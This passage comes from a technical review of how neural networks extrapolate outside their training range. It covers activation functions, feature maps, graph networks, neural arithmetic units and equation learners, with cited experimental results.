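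Linear regression without an intercept would recover the target in all of these restricted cases, because it needs only d linearly independent examples. The network needs more varied data because it can also represent functions with different slopes in different directions. Xu and colleagues suggest this may help explain why accidental correlations in training data harm extrapolation. If camels in a collection of photographs appear only in deserts, some combinations of animal and background are missing, so the data do not cover all directions.

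### High confidence far from the data

Straight continuations have a different consequence in classifiers. A classifier with several classes calculates a score fₖ(x) for each class k and usually converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of class k = exp(fₖ(x)) / (exp(f₁(x)) + exp(f₂(x)) + …).

A classifier's confidence is the largest of its class probabilities. Far enough along a ray, every score of a ReLU network changes linearly with distance. The class whose score rises fastest ends up with the highest score, and its lead grows without limit. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a lead of 7 gives 99.9%.

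Hein and colleagues prove that confidence approaches 100% along almost every ray, for ReLU networks of any finite size and depth. The only condition is that no two classes have scores with exactly the same slopes in any region, so the result holds however the network was trained. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means that the network reaches the same confidence farther along the ray.

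The result depends on the type of unit. Hein and colleagues also analyse networks whose units respond only near particular points in the input space. Far from those points, all the scores approach zero, so the classifier gives every class about the same probability.

They tested the prediction on image classifiers by multiplying the pixel values of 10,000 random noise images by a factor α, which they increased for each image until the network was 99.9% confident. They repeated the test on networks they had trained differently, by searching near each noise image for the image with the highest confidence and penalising that confidence. The table gives the median α for classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), and small photographs in 10 or 100 categories (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

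| Training images | Median α, ordinary training | Median α, modified training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The modified training pushed high confidence farther from the training data on three of the four datasets but did not prevent it. On MNIST, the distance became extremely large. On CIFAR-100, the median did not change.

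Most of the multiplied images were invalid because their pixel values exceeded the permitted maximum. The theorem assumes that inputs can move an unlimited distance, so it does not directly apply to ordinary images. Hein and colleagues also tested the multiplied images after mapping them back into the valid range. The ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of them. The modified training reduced this share to at most 3.4% on three datasets, but only to 50.2% on SVHN.

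### Finite width, greater depth and layer normalisation

Theorem 1 covers infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. Networks used in practice have finite width, and Guo, He and Morel (2026) stress in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* that a fixed kernel does not describe them. The kernels of these networks change during training in ways that depend on the data, and the best networks predict much better than their fixed-kernel counterparts.

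Guo and colleagues build on a formula that Domingos introduced in 2020 and that allows for a changing kernel. Let Kₛ be the kernel at training time s, and let gᵢ(s) be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output. After training for a time T on n examples, the network is

f(x) = f₀(x) − (1/n) Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ Kₛ(x, xᵢ) gᵢ(s) ds,

where f₀ is the network before training. Each example's contribution is added up over the whole of training. At any moment, the kernel of a finite ReLU network is itself a straight line in x beyond the network's last bend, so the formula is consistent with a straight continuation. But the slope now depends on the full history of training, and the formula does not give it in advance.

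The formula assumes infinitely small steps computed on the whole dataset. Guo and colleagues extend it to finite steps computed on random batches, with an error proportional to the step size. But their proof requires smooth activation functions, so it excludes ReLU.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study deeper networks, again in the infinitely wide case. With ReLU units and any number of layers, doubling an already large x roughly doubles K(x, x′) if x and x′ point in broadly similar directions. They use this to construct a training set for which the trained network's average output grows without limit. This result is weaker than Theorem 1 because it applies to specially chosen data and shows only that the output is unbounded.

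They also prove that layer normalisation prevents this growth. It rescales the signals in a layer, separately for each input, to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a very large input no longer produces very large signals. With one such operation anywhere in the network, K(x, x) stays below some constant C for every x, and the average output of the trained network also stays bounded.

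The bound printed in the paper grows only with the square root of the largest training output. It can't be right in general, because doubling every training output doubles the network's average prediction. A standard argument about kernels gives a corrected bound,

√(C/λ) · √(y₁² + y₂² + … + yₙ²),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. The conclusion that the output stays bounded still holds.

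This guarantee depends on gradient descent as well as on the architecture. Ziomek and colleagues show that some networks with layer normalisation fit their training data as well as possible and still have unbounded outputs. Training in the NTK regime does not produce these networks.

Ziomek and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units to fit a sine, a straight line and a parabola, using five random starts. Without layer normalisation, the networks continued the trend at the edge of the training range in a straight line. With it, their outputs soon levelled off, wherever in the network the normalisation was placed. On the linear target, only the networks without normalisation extrapolated correctly. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim of unbounded error to regression networks without normalisation because some other networks drift towards a constant.

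## How tanh, GELU, quadratic and sine units continue

A ReLU network ends in straight lines because each of its units does. Networks with other activation functions continue differently. With one hidden layer, the continuation also depends on what each unit does when its input z is large and positive or large and negative.

| Unit | σ(z) | Continuation of the network |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | Levels off |
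| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | Levels off |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | Straight line |
| SiLU, or Swish | z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | Straight line |
| Quadratic | z² | Parabola |
| Sine | sin z | Sum of waves |

Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

### Tanh and sigmoid

Far to the right, tanh(wx + b) is close to 1 if w is positive and close to −1 if w is negative. The network's output therefore approaches the offset c, plus the sum of a over the units with positive w, minus the sum of a over the units with negative w. Far to the left, the two sums swap signs. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda prove in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* that tanh networks of any depth approach a constant in every direction.

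The constant at which a network of tanh or sigmoid units levels off can be far from the target's value at the edge of the training range. Rocha and colleagues trained 64 sigmoid units on x² between −3 and 3. The target is 9 at both edges, but the network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. It kept rising beyond the training range because its units saturate at different distances. A tanh unit with w = 1 and no offset comes within 0.01 of its plateau at x = 2.65, but one with w = 0.1 does so only at x = 26.5.

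If the target also levels off, the error stays limited even when the network has learned nothing about the region outside the training range. This probably helped the tanh and sigmoid networks do better than the ReLU network in the soil experiment described earlier, since settlement under a constant load slows over time.

Xu and colleagues trained tanh networks on several targets and found that the networks extrapolated well only when the target was built from tanh functions and the training range was wide enough. They trained on inputs from −100 to 100 and tested on inputs from −200 to 200. Since tanh x is within 0.005 of its plateau once |x| exceeds 3, with one input about 97% of the training range was already flat, and the network only had to continue a constant value from its training data. Data from −0.5 to 0.5 would give much less information about the plateau, because tanh x stays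 within 8% of the line y = x there.

A sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh, so one sigmoid unit can reproduce a tanh target exactly. This fits the results of Dakhmouche and Gorji, whose standard sigmoid network had a far smaller out-of-range error on tanh than on sine.

### GELU

GELU, which is common in transformers (the architecture behind most language models), is a smoothed ReLU. A GELU unit is almost flat for large negative z and almost equal to z for large positive z. Rocha and colleagues found by measurement that GELU networks usually grow on both sides of the training range, even though each unit grows in only one direction.

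The expectation fails because the flat side of a unit depends on the sign of its input weight. A unit with positive w is flat on the left, and a unit with negative w is flat on the right. Adding one of each gives

xΦ(x) + (−x)Φ(−x) = x(2Φ(x) − 1),

which approaches |x| in both directions, although neither unit grows in more than one.

The trained network had 64 units and learned x² between −3 and 3. It had 34 positive input weights and 30 negative ones. As with ReLU, the slope far to the right is the sum of aw over the units with positive w, which was 5.50. The slope far to the left was −5.93. The network returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the true value is 40,000.

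Rocha and colleagues repeated the measurement with widths from 4 to 128 and three random starts, and the outputs of 14 of the 15 networks grew on both sides. In the exception, training had made every input weight positive, so the left side flattened. A network can therefore behave like a single unit, but fitting a parabola, which rises on both sides, generally takes both positive and negative input weights.

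Ziyin and colleagues noted in 2020 that their proof for ReLU extends to activations such as Swish, which approach ReLU for large positive and negative inputs. The proof implies that these networks continue in a straight line, but it doesn't determine the slope, which could be zero.

Between −6 and 6, the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks. Rocha and colleagues attribute this to its two opposing straight tails, but a ReLU network has those too. A likelier reason is that GELU units bend gradually, so some of the curvature continues past the edge of the data.

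### Activations learned from data

In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), training also adjusts the shape of the activation functions. *Free-Knots Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (2025) describes the original form of these functions as a weighted sum of a SiLU function and a spline (a curve made by joining short polynomial pieces on a grid).

Beyond the grid, the spline contributes nothing and only the SiLU part remains. According to *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026), a KAN that receives many inputs from outside its grid works essentially like an ordinary SiLU network. The paper's method widens the grid whenever a training input falls outside it, but this does not help with inputs that first appear after training. *GS-KAN* (2025) instead holds each learned function at its boundary value outside the grid, so its units level off like tanh units. In both designs, the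 designer chooses whether the function continues far from the grid as a line or a plateau, and the freely trained part of the activation does not affect that shape.

### Quadratic units

One hidden layer of quadratic units computes a sum of terms a(wx + b)², which is a polynomial of degree at most two. If the target is a parabola and the data contain no noise, three different training inputs determine all its coefficients. A network that fits the data exactly therefore matches the parabola at any distance from the training range.

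Each further hidden layer squares the results of the previous one and doubles the maximum degree, to 4 with two hidden layers and 8 with three. Xu and colleagues trained such networks on quadratic functions of one or eight inputs between −1 and 1, and tested them between −5 and 5. Networks with one hidden layer extrapolated well, but those with three did not.

The deeper network can also represent a parabola if its higher powers cancel, though a good fit inside the training range doesn't require them to cancel exactly. A leftover term of 0.001x⁸ is never larger than 0.001 between −1 and 1, but reaches 391 at x = 5, where x² is 25.

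Other polynomial architectures have the same weakness. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025) gives a theorem that networks which multiply the outputs of layers together continue along any direction as a polynomial of limited degree. It also warns that knowing the degree is not enough to extrapolate correctly.

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, replaced half of the ReLU units in each layer with quadratic units and identity units (whose output equals their input). The mixed networks extrapolated polynomials of degree two and three much better than pure ReLU networks. Identity units matter for the cubic because they carry x forward unchanged. The quadratic units in the next layer can then multiply x by x², since (x² + x)² − (x² − x)² = 4x³.

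### Periodic units and the problem of frequency

The standard activations all continue as a straight line or a constant outside the training range, so they fail on periodic targets. A sine unit is periodic and could continue such a target correctly, but gradient descent often fails to find the right frequency.

Suppose a single unit sin(wx) has to learn sin x from inputs spread evenly between −L and L. For large L, its average squared error is approximately

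1 − sin((w − 1)L) / ((w − 1)L).

The error is zero at w = 1 and rises to a peak about 4.5/L away on either side. If w starts beyond a peak, gradient descent moves it away from 1 into another dip. With L = 5π, which gives five full periods of data, w has to start within about 0.3 of the correct value. A wider training range determines the frequency more precisely but makes it harder to find.

Xu and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they trained cosine networks on cos(2πx) between −100 and 100, or 200 periods. They used only one or two inputs because cosine units are hard to train with more, and they reported only networks whose average percentage error on the training data was below 100%. These networks extrapolated well. The selection used no information from outside the training range, but the result does not show how often training failed.

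### Snake

Ziyin and colleagues blame the difficulty on the fact that a sine both rises and falls. They proposed an activation called Snake,

Snake(z) = z + sin²(az)/a,

where a sets the frequency. Its slope is 1 + sin(2az), which is never negative, so Snake keeps a repeating pattern without ever decreasing. Two Snake units with opposite inputs add up to

Snake(z) + Snake(−z) = (1 − cos(2az))/a,

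a pure wave, because the linear parts cancel. With enough units, a network can build the Fourier series of a periodic function, which expresses it as a sum of waves. Their "universal extrapolation theorem" states that one-layer Snake networks can come as close as desired to any continuous periodic function with a piecewise continuous derivative, over the whole line. But the theorem only says that suitable weights exist, and it holds equally for plain sine units, so it gives no reason to prefer Snake.

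In Ziyin and colleagues' experiment on sin x, a Snake network with a = 10 continued the wave with the right frequency but a slightly wrong amplitude. ReLU and tanh networks did not continue it. Ziyin and colleagues recommend setting a between 5 and 50 for periodic tasks and to about 0.5 for others, so choosing a involves a guess about the target. On sin x + sin(4x)/4, a network with a = 1 treated the faster wave as noise, while one with a = 16 seemed to learn both waves.

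They also trained a Snake network on 25 readings of one person's body temperature over ten days, none taken between midnight and 8 a.m. Its predictions stayed within the normal range, with a daily low at about 4 a.m. ReLU and tanh networks predicted more than 39 °C twenty days after the last reading. The daily low agrees with what physiologists know, but there were no later readings to test the forecasts against.

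For the US stock market, the training data ended in January 2020. Over the next four months, Snake's squared error was 0.0089, against 0.0113 for ReLU and 0.0236 for sine units. Ziyin and colleagues then extended the forecast, which predicted a recession from May 2020 until about early 2022. US share prices rose strongly over that period, so the low error in the first four months was poor evidence that the network had found a real economic cycle.

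### A larger test of periodic activations

Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, tested these activations on a broader set of signals. They built the signals from sines, square waves, sawtooths and other repeating shapes, and scaled them to lie between −1 and 1. Training covered five periods on each side of zero, and the test extended to ten. On signals without noise, the mean squared errors outside the training range were:

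| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Sine units | 0.209 |
| Snake, fixed a | 0.375 |
| Snake, learned a | 0.391 |
| x + sin x units | 5.095 |
| Recurrent networks | 0.071 to 0.081 |
| Search over periods | 0.046 to 0.050 |

For comparison, predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 0.5 on a sine wave with amplitude 1. An error above 4 is possible only if some predictions fall outside the range from −1 to 1, which would happen if the linear parts of the x + sin x units failed to cancel.

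In a simpler experiment, Belcak and Wattenhofer trained a single Snake unit on data from another Snake function with a = 1. They started a between 0.7 and 1.3, but most runs settled in a nearby local minimum and only a minority reached 1. Larger Snake networks often raised their frequencies instead. The wave in a Snake unit is only 1/a high, so at high frequencies the unit is almost linear, and the networks used these nearly linear units to fit the data. Making Snake non-decreasing therefore did not solve the frequency problem. They accept that Snake networks can roughly continue a signal whose frequency is known beforehand.

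The two most successful methods, the recurrent networks and the period search, used different information. The recurrent networks predicted each value from the previous seven, so they did not have to map a position directly to an output. The search trained small ReLU networks on each input's position within a guessed period and kept the guesses with the lowest in-range error. Its initial guesses were between 0.5 and 1, the same interval as the true periods.

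Later designs combine periodic and ordinary units. *FAN* (2024) introduced a layer that outputs cos(xW), sin(xW) and σ(xV + B) together, in the notation of *SEMamba++* (2026). Training sets W, V and B, so the network still has to learn its frequencies. In *FAN*'s tests, it followed periodic functions far better than an ordinary feedforward network, a KAN or a transformer, both inside and outside the training range. *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues, 2025) uses no periodic units and instead gives the network a binary encoding of x. Aguilar and colleagues supply sin x and cos x as inputs, which fixes the frequency before training.

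### Matching the unit to the target

Xu and colleagues conclude that networks can extrapolate well when the activation resembles the target function. *Robust extrapolation using physics-related activation functions in neural networks for nuclear masses* (2025) is an applied example. It replaced standard activations with functions common in nuclear physics and reports better predictions than conventional networks inside and outside the training data.

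An activation function that resembles the target is not enough for correct extrapolation. Rocha and colleagues require that the network can represent the target exactly and that the training data determine which of the network's possible functions is the right one. Four-layer quadratic networks can represent the target exactly and still miss it because the fit leaves small high-order terms. With sine units, training must also reach the right weights in practice.

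The greater difficulty is having to know the target's form in advance. Between −π and π, the sine is almost identical to its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, so a low error in that range does not show whether to use a sine network, which suits the sine, or a deep quadratic network, which suits the polynomial.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a mixture of activations reduces this need, because training favours simple solutions and so will end up using the units that suit the task. They support this with a second experiment, in which the same mixture helped a transformer predict moving and colliding objects at unfamiliar speeds and sizes, though they describe their experiments as small proofs of concept. The mixture also contained exactly the units that polynomials need, and one of the two physical tasks was parabolic motion, which a polynomial describes. A more varied network can also do worse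 than a standard one, as Dakhmouche and Gorji's did on the tanh target, whose shape the standard network's units already matched.

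## Input features and architectures that make extrapolation work

A *feature map* is a fixed transformation of the input, such as x to (sin x, cos x), applied before the network's first layer. With a suitable map, an input outside the training range can have the same features as one inside it.

### Wrapping the line around a circle

The point (sin x, cos x) lies on a circle of radius 1 and goes round once each time x increases by 2π, so a network that takes sin x and cos x as inputs receives the same values for x and x + 2π. The training range from −π to π covers the whole circle. Every x beyond π therefore has the same features as some x in the training range, and the network only needs to interpolate between training points on the circle.

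Aguilar and colleagues also trained their tanh network on these two features instead of x. Its error on the sine between π and 3π fell from 155.9% to 0.3%, while its in-range error stayed at 0.3%. Pretrained models also extrapolated the sine much better with these features.

A network that receives only sin x and cos x repeats every 2π, whatever its weights. Its extrapolation is wrong if the data come from the sine's degree-9 Taylor polynomial, and noisy in-range data may not be enough to distinguish that polynomial from the sine. The network's predictions have an out-of-range error of 99.8% when measured against the polynomial.

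The training data must also cover the circle. Examples from −π to 0 cover only half of it and leave the network's output on the other half unconstrained. Linear regression on the two features needs less coverage, because two noiseless examples are normally enough to find the coefficients for sin x, which are 1 on sin x and 0 on cos x. For networks with d periodic inputs, Aguilar and colleagues found that good extrapolation required roughly 4ᵈ examples, or 256 for four inputs and about 65,000 for eight.

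They also tried slightly wrong maps. With sin 0.9x and cos 0.9x in place of sin x and cos x, the root-mean-square error outside the range was 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the exact map and 0.554 for no map. Inside the range, the error was lower with the wrong frequency (0.004) than with the right one (0.008), so the in-range error could not be used to detect the mistake. In a test with four interacting inputs, applying the correct map to only some of them gave errors between 0.503 and 0.599, worse than the 0.353 with no map.

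### Logarithms and the choice of model

Other transformations turn the target into a straight line without wrapping the inputs. If y = axᵝ, then log y = log a + β log x, which is a straight line in log x. For an exponential, y = aeᵝˣ, log y is a straight line in x.

Aguilar and colleagues compared x² with 4ˣ⁻¹. Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and they differ by at most about 0.26 between those points. At x = 10, x² is 100 and 4ˣ⁻¹ is 262,144. The table shows the results for training data drawn from x² between 1 and 2, with noise of standard deviation 0.2, and test inputs from 2 to 10.

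| Coordinates | Model | In-range error | Out-of-range error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | Network | 1.2% | 85.1% |
| log x and log y | Linear regression | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| log x and log y | Network | 1.4% | 83.3% |
| x and log y | Linear regression | 3.2% | Over 9,999% |

Taking the logarithm compresses the inputs, but the model still has to extrapolate, because log x runs from 0 to 0.69 in training and up to 2.30 in testing. Linear regression continues in a straight line, which is correct here. The network received the same coordinates but made little use of them. Always predicting 4, the value at the edge of the training range, would have given an error of about 90%.

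Linear regression on logarithms also extrapolated better than neural networks on data from real planets. Kepler's third law makes a planet's orbital period proportional to its distance from the star to the power 1.5, divided by the square root of the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues trained on 1,881 planets within half the Earth–Sun distance of their star and tested on 481 planets farther out. Linear regression on the logarithms estimated the exponents of distance and mass as 1.493 and −0.493, and its error on the farther planets was 3.8%. A neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 60.9%, and one given the raw distances and masses had an error of 79.0%.

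A network sometimes extrapolates better than linear regression on the same features. The function sin x cos 2x equals ½(sin 3x − sin x), and no weighted sum of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x contains the sin 3x term. With those four features, linear regression had an out-of-range error of about 82%, while a network had 2.5% because it can compute sin 3x from sin x as 3 sin x − 4 sin³x. The features are periodic, so the network only has to interpolate.

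### Graph networks

The needed nonlinearity can also be built into the architecture. Xu and colleagues studied this in graph neural networks, which work on nodes joined by edges. At each step, for each neighbour of a node, a small feedforward network combines the current values of both nodes and the weight of the edge between them. The graph network then aggregates the results, usually by adding them, to get the node's new values.

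Consider the task of finding the shortest path from a starting node to every other node. The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves it by repeating the update

dₖ(u) = the minimum, over neighbours v of u, of dₖ₋₁(v) + w(v, u),

where dₖ(u) is the shortest distance to u in at most k steps and w(v, u) is the length of the edge. If the graph network aggregates by taking a minimum, its small network has to learn only the addition dₖ₋₁(v) + w(v, u). This is linear, and ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions given suitable data. If it aggregates by adding, the small network has to supply a nonlinear function that makes the sum behave like a minimum, and a ReLU network will generally get that wrong beyond the training range.

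Xu and colleagues generalise this into a hypothesis they call linear algorithmic alignment: a network can extrapolate well if its architecture or features contain the task's nonlinear steps, so that the trained parts need to learn only linear steps. They prove this for the simple task of finding a graph's maximum degree, the largest number of edges at any node. If all the nodes have the same features and the training graphs are varied enough, a one-layer network in the NTK regime that ends by taking a maximum learns this function exactly. A network that only adds does not extrapolate well.

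The experiments tested networks on graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures, edge weights and node features. Networks with the right maximum or minimum operation built in extrapolated well on both tasks, while networks that used addition instead did not. The difference was much smaller inside the training range, where an ordinary network can approximate the missing operation.

They also tried changing the features instead. To predict the motion of bodies under gravity, a network has to work out how the pull between two bodies depends on their masses and separation. Xu and colleagues calculated the expression

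mᵥ(xᵥ − xᵤ)/|xᵥ − xᵤ|³

for each pair of bodies and attached it to the edge between them. This added no information, since the network already had every mass m and position x, but it improved predictions for unfamiliar masses and distances.

Even a network with the right architecture can fail if it is trained on unsuitable graphs. For maximum degree, errors were higher after training on cycles, in which every node has degree 2. For shortest paths, errors were higher when the training graphs had very few or very many edges.

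The hypothesis also depends on the trained parts learning the linear steps correctly, which they may not do. In a chemistry simulation, Aguilar and colleagues used features in which the reaction rate was exactly linear. Linear regression on these features had no error, but a network's out-of-range error was 16.9%, compared with 24.4% when it was given the raw concentrations.

### Neural arithmetic units

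Arithmetic operations are a natural choice to build into a network. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained small networks to return their own input, a number between −5 and 5. With every nonlinear activation they tried, the networks failed on numbers outside that range.

They proposed two units. The neural accumulator (NAC) computes a weighted sum Wx without an offset or activation function. Each weight has the form tanh(p)σ(q), where p and q are trained numbers and σ is the sigmoid. This keeps the weight between −1 and 1 and biases it toward −1, 0 or 1, the values at which the unit subtracts, ignores or adds an input.

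The second path of the neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU) computes exp(W log(|x| + ε)), where the small constant ε avoids the logarithm of zero. Because exp(log a + log b) = ab, two weights of 1 multiply the inputs, while weights of 1 and −1 divide them. A trained gate selects between the two paths.

In the main test, a and b were sums over parts of a longer list of inputs, and the units had to learn which parts to sum as well as which operation to apply. The table gives out-of-range errors on a scale where 0 is perfect and 100 is the error of an untrained network. The standard network uses a ReLU capped at 6.

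| Target | Standard network | NAC | NALU |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 42.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| a × b | 10.1 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| a ÷ b | 37.2 | 61.3 | 0.7 |
| √a | 10.3 | 16.4 | 0.0 |

The units also work as parts of larger networks. Trask and colleagues trained recurrent networks to count handwritten digits in series of 10 images and tested them on series of 1,000, in which each digit appears about 100 times. The average error in a count was 3.3 with a NAC and 198.5 with an LSTM, a standard recurrent network.

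Division was less reliable: when the inputs arrived one at a time, the NALU's error was 0.0 inside the training range and over 999 outside it. Trask and colleagues explain that a very small denominator magnifies small errors. The multiplying path also discards signs, so it returns 6 for −2 × 3. *Rodent* (2019), a paper on learning differential equations, rejected the NALU because it handled negative inputs poorly and trained unstably. *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance* (2019) credits two students with first showing that the NALU does not converge consistently.

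Madsen and Johansen, in *Neural Arithmetic Units* (2020), replaced the NALU with separate units for addition and multiplication. Their multiplication unit (NMU) computes the product of the factors

Wᵢxᵢ + 1 − Wᵢ

over all the inputs, with each weight Wᵢ between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 makes the factor xᵢ, and a weight of 0 makes it 1, which leaves the input out. No logarithm is involved, so negative inputs cause no difficulty.

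The weights have to be almost exactly 0 or 1. If an irrelevant input has a weight of 0.01 and stays between 0 and 2 in training, its factor stays between 0.99 and 1.01 and hardly affects the result. But when the input is 100, the factor is 1.99 and the answer is nearly twice what it should be. Training therefore adds a penalty for weights in between. *Learning Division with Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) makes this penalty proportional to the average of min(|W|, 1 − |W|), which is zero only when every weight is −1, 0 or 1.

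The Neural Multiplication Unit (NMU) succeeded more often than the Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit (NALU) on multiplication and converged faster. On the simplest task, multiplying two inputs, *Improving the Robustness of Neural Multiplication Units with Reversible Stochasticity* (2022) reports success in every run, with errors below 10⁻¹². But the NMU can compute only polynomials, so it cannot divide. *Neural Power Units* (2020) concluded that none of the units then available solved simple arithmetic completely. Researchers were still proposing new units in 2025, including the one in *The Domain Mixed Unit* (2025).

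Other work trains systems to carry out arithmetic digit by digit. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) supplies the intermediate steps during training and reports correct answers for decimal addition up to at least 2,450 digits and decimal multiplication up to at least 180. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) proves that the procedures its selected models learned are exact. Proof matters because random tests can miss rare failures. An earlier system, the Neural GPU, got more than 99% of random 100-digit decimal multiplications right but failed on some inputs with long carries or symmetric patterns.

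### Networks that learn equations

An arithmetic unit suits one kind of formula, but equation learners include a wider range of operations and rely on training to select a few. Martius and Lampert (2016) introduced this design as EQL in *Extrapolation and learning equations*. Its hidden layers contain identity, sine, cosine and sigmoid units, along with units that multiply two values.

Training has three phases. For the first quarter, the weights train without a penalty. A penalty on their absolute size then pushes many of them to zero, which leaves a short formula. For the last 5% of training, the penalty is off and weights near zero are fixed at zero, so the remaining weights can fit the data without being pulled towards zero.

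Martius and Lampert then ranked networks trained with different settings by in-range error and by the number of units in use, and picked the network with the best combination of the two. They reasoned that cos x is simpler than its truncated series 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24 and so more likely to be the right formula.

EQL found the sine function in the equations of a swinging pendulum. It was trained on angles and speeds between −2 and 2 and tested out to ±4, where its root-mean-square error was 0.016. That was close to the noise of 0.01 in the training data, while a tanh network's error was 0.364. In an independent application, *Estimating Calabi-Yau Hypersurface and Triangulation Counts with Equation Learners* (2018) found that an ordinary network increasingly underestimated certain counts from string theory beyond its training range, and that EQL extrapolated significantly better.

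The design has several weaknesses:

- **Missing operations.** The equations for a pendulum on a moving cart contain a division, which EQL lacks. Its error far from the training data was 0.180, hardly better than the tanh network's 0.195.
- **Local minima.** One target contained (1 + x₂)sin(πx₁). In nine of ten runs, training settled on a different formula that fitted the data but failed outside the range. When Martius and Lampert removed the cosine units, which the target did not need, EQL found the right formula.
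- **Misleading simplicity.** For a target that contained x₂ multiplied by a cosine, the selection rule chose a formula with five units over the true one, which needs at least six. The chosen formula replaced the product with a sum of two waves. This worked well for x₂ between −2 and 2, but the waves are bounded and the true product grows without limit.

In *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018) added division. Denominators near zero produce very large gradients, so their division unit returns zero when the denominator is below a threshold that shrinks during training. They also periodically trained on unlabelled inputs from the wider test range, penalising small or negative denominators and very large outputs. The method therefore relies on knowing in advance that the function's values stay moderate outside the training range.

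On sin(πx₁)/(x₂² + 1), the new network found the correct formula in all ten runs. It also learned a model of a simulated pendulum on a cart from two 20-second runs of random movements, in which the pendulum mostly hung down. In most trials the model was accurate enough to swing the pendulum up and balance it. A model based on an ordinary network never came close to balancing it.

Randomly generated formulas were harder. When Sahoo and colleagues selected models using only in-range error and simplicity, measured by the number of units, they failed to identify the right formula in most cases. With 40 labelled points from outside the training range, they learned six of the eight formulas satisfactorily. Considering simplicity alongside these points made the selection worse, so they dropped it.

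More recent work has widened the set of available formulas, but this difficulty remains. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) uses complex numbers to train networks for formulas with division. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for equation discovery, notes that such networks can be expected to recover only formulas that fit their architecture. *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data* (2026) notes that results also depend on how the data were sampled, how noisy they are and which formulas the method favours.

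*Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports a test problem on which four equation-finding methods disagreed. They returned a sum of hyperbolic tangents, a ratio of polynomials, an expression with a cosine, and the constant 2.

### Who supplies the structure?

All of these methods need a person to choose the period, the operation or the list of allowed operations, so arguably they move the extrapolation problem from the network to its designer. Xu and colleagues largely accept this, and say that encoding the right nonlinearity often takes domain expertise or an extensive search over models.

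Sometimes the knowledge required is modest. Aguilar and colleagues trained an image network to detect tumours in tissue samples from three hospitals and tested it on a fourth, which stained its samples differently. The chance that the network scored a random tumour image higher than a random normal one was 0.754 on the raw images and 0.984 after a correction based on how dyes absorb light. Simply standardising each image's colour channels did as well (0.987). Not every transformation helped, since a random recolouring lowered the score to 0.631.

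Training does not reliably discover the features a network needs to extrapolate. Aguilar and colleagues tested this on sequences in which the correct label depended on the position t only through a pattern of period P. With sin(2πt/P) and cos(2πt/P) as inputs, three architectures labelled positions beyond the training range with an average error of at most about 0.2%. When training had to find the frequencies itself, it did not do so reliably, even though it could have learned the exact features. Equation learners search more widely, but they can also learn the wrong formula.

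A designer with many candidate maps can also try to screen them with a diagnostic proposed by Aguilar and colleagues. It uses SINDy, a *sparse regression* method, which describes a quantity using as few terms as possible from a given list. For each map, SINDy fits the target, or its rate of change, with a short polynomial in the new coordinates. The diagnostic is that polynomial's error outside the training range. For example, if u = sin x and v = cos x, the rate of change of u is exactly v, so a correct fit has no error at any distance.

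They tried it on 35 combinations of function and feature map, each labelled right or wrong in advance. The error was at most 0.00004 for the right maps and at least 0.096 for the wrong ones. The rank correlation between the error and the labels was 0.82, about the highest possible with only two label values and 12 of the 35 combinations labelled right.

Most of these functions can be written exactly as a short polynomial in some coordinates, which favours the method. For tanh(5 sin x cos 2x), none of the maps gave an exact fit, and the diagnostic could not rank them. The diagnostic can also reject a usable map. The rate of change of sin 2x is exactly 2(cos²x − sin²x), a polynomial in sin x and cos x, but the fit based on those coordinates had an error of 0.096, and Aguilar and colleagues had labelled that map as wrong. They describe the diagnostic as correlated with the right map, "not as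 a guaranteed selector".

The diagnostic also requires the target's values or rates of change outside the training range. The designer can use it to avoid training a network for every candidate map, but still has to collect data from the region where the network will extrapolate.

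## How the loss and the supervision change predictions outside the range

Two networks with the same architecture, input features and training examples can make different predictions outside the training range if their losses differ. The losses may measure errors differently, and one may also use information beyond the target function's values, such as its slopes or a differential equation it satisfies.

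### The best constant answer

Suppose a network had to give the same answer c to every input. The answer with the lowest average training loss,

(ℓ(c, y₁) + ℓ(c, y₂) + … + ℓ(c, yₙ)) / n,

is the *optimal constant solution*. It depends on the labels and the loss ℓ but not on the inputs.

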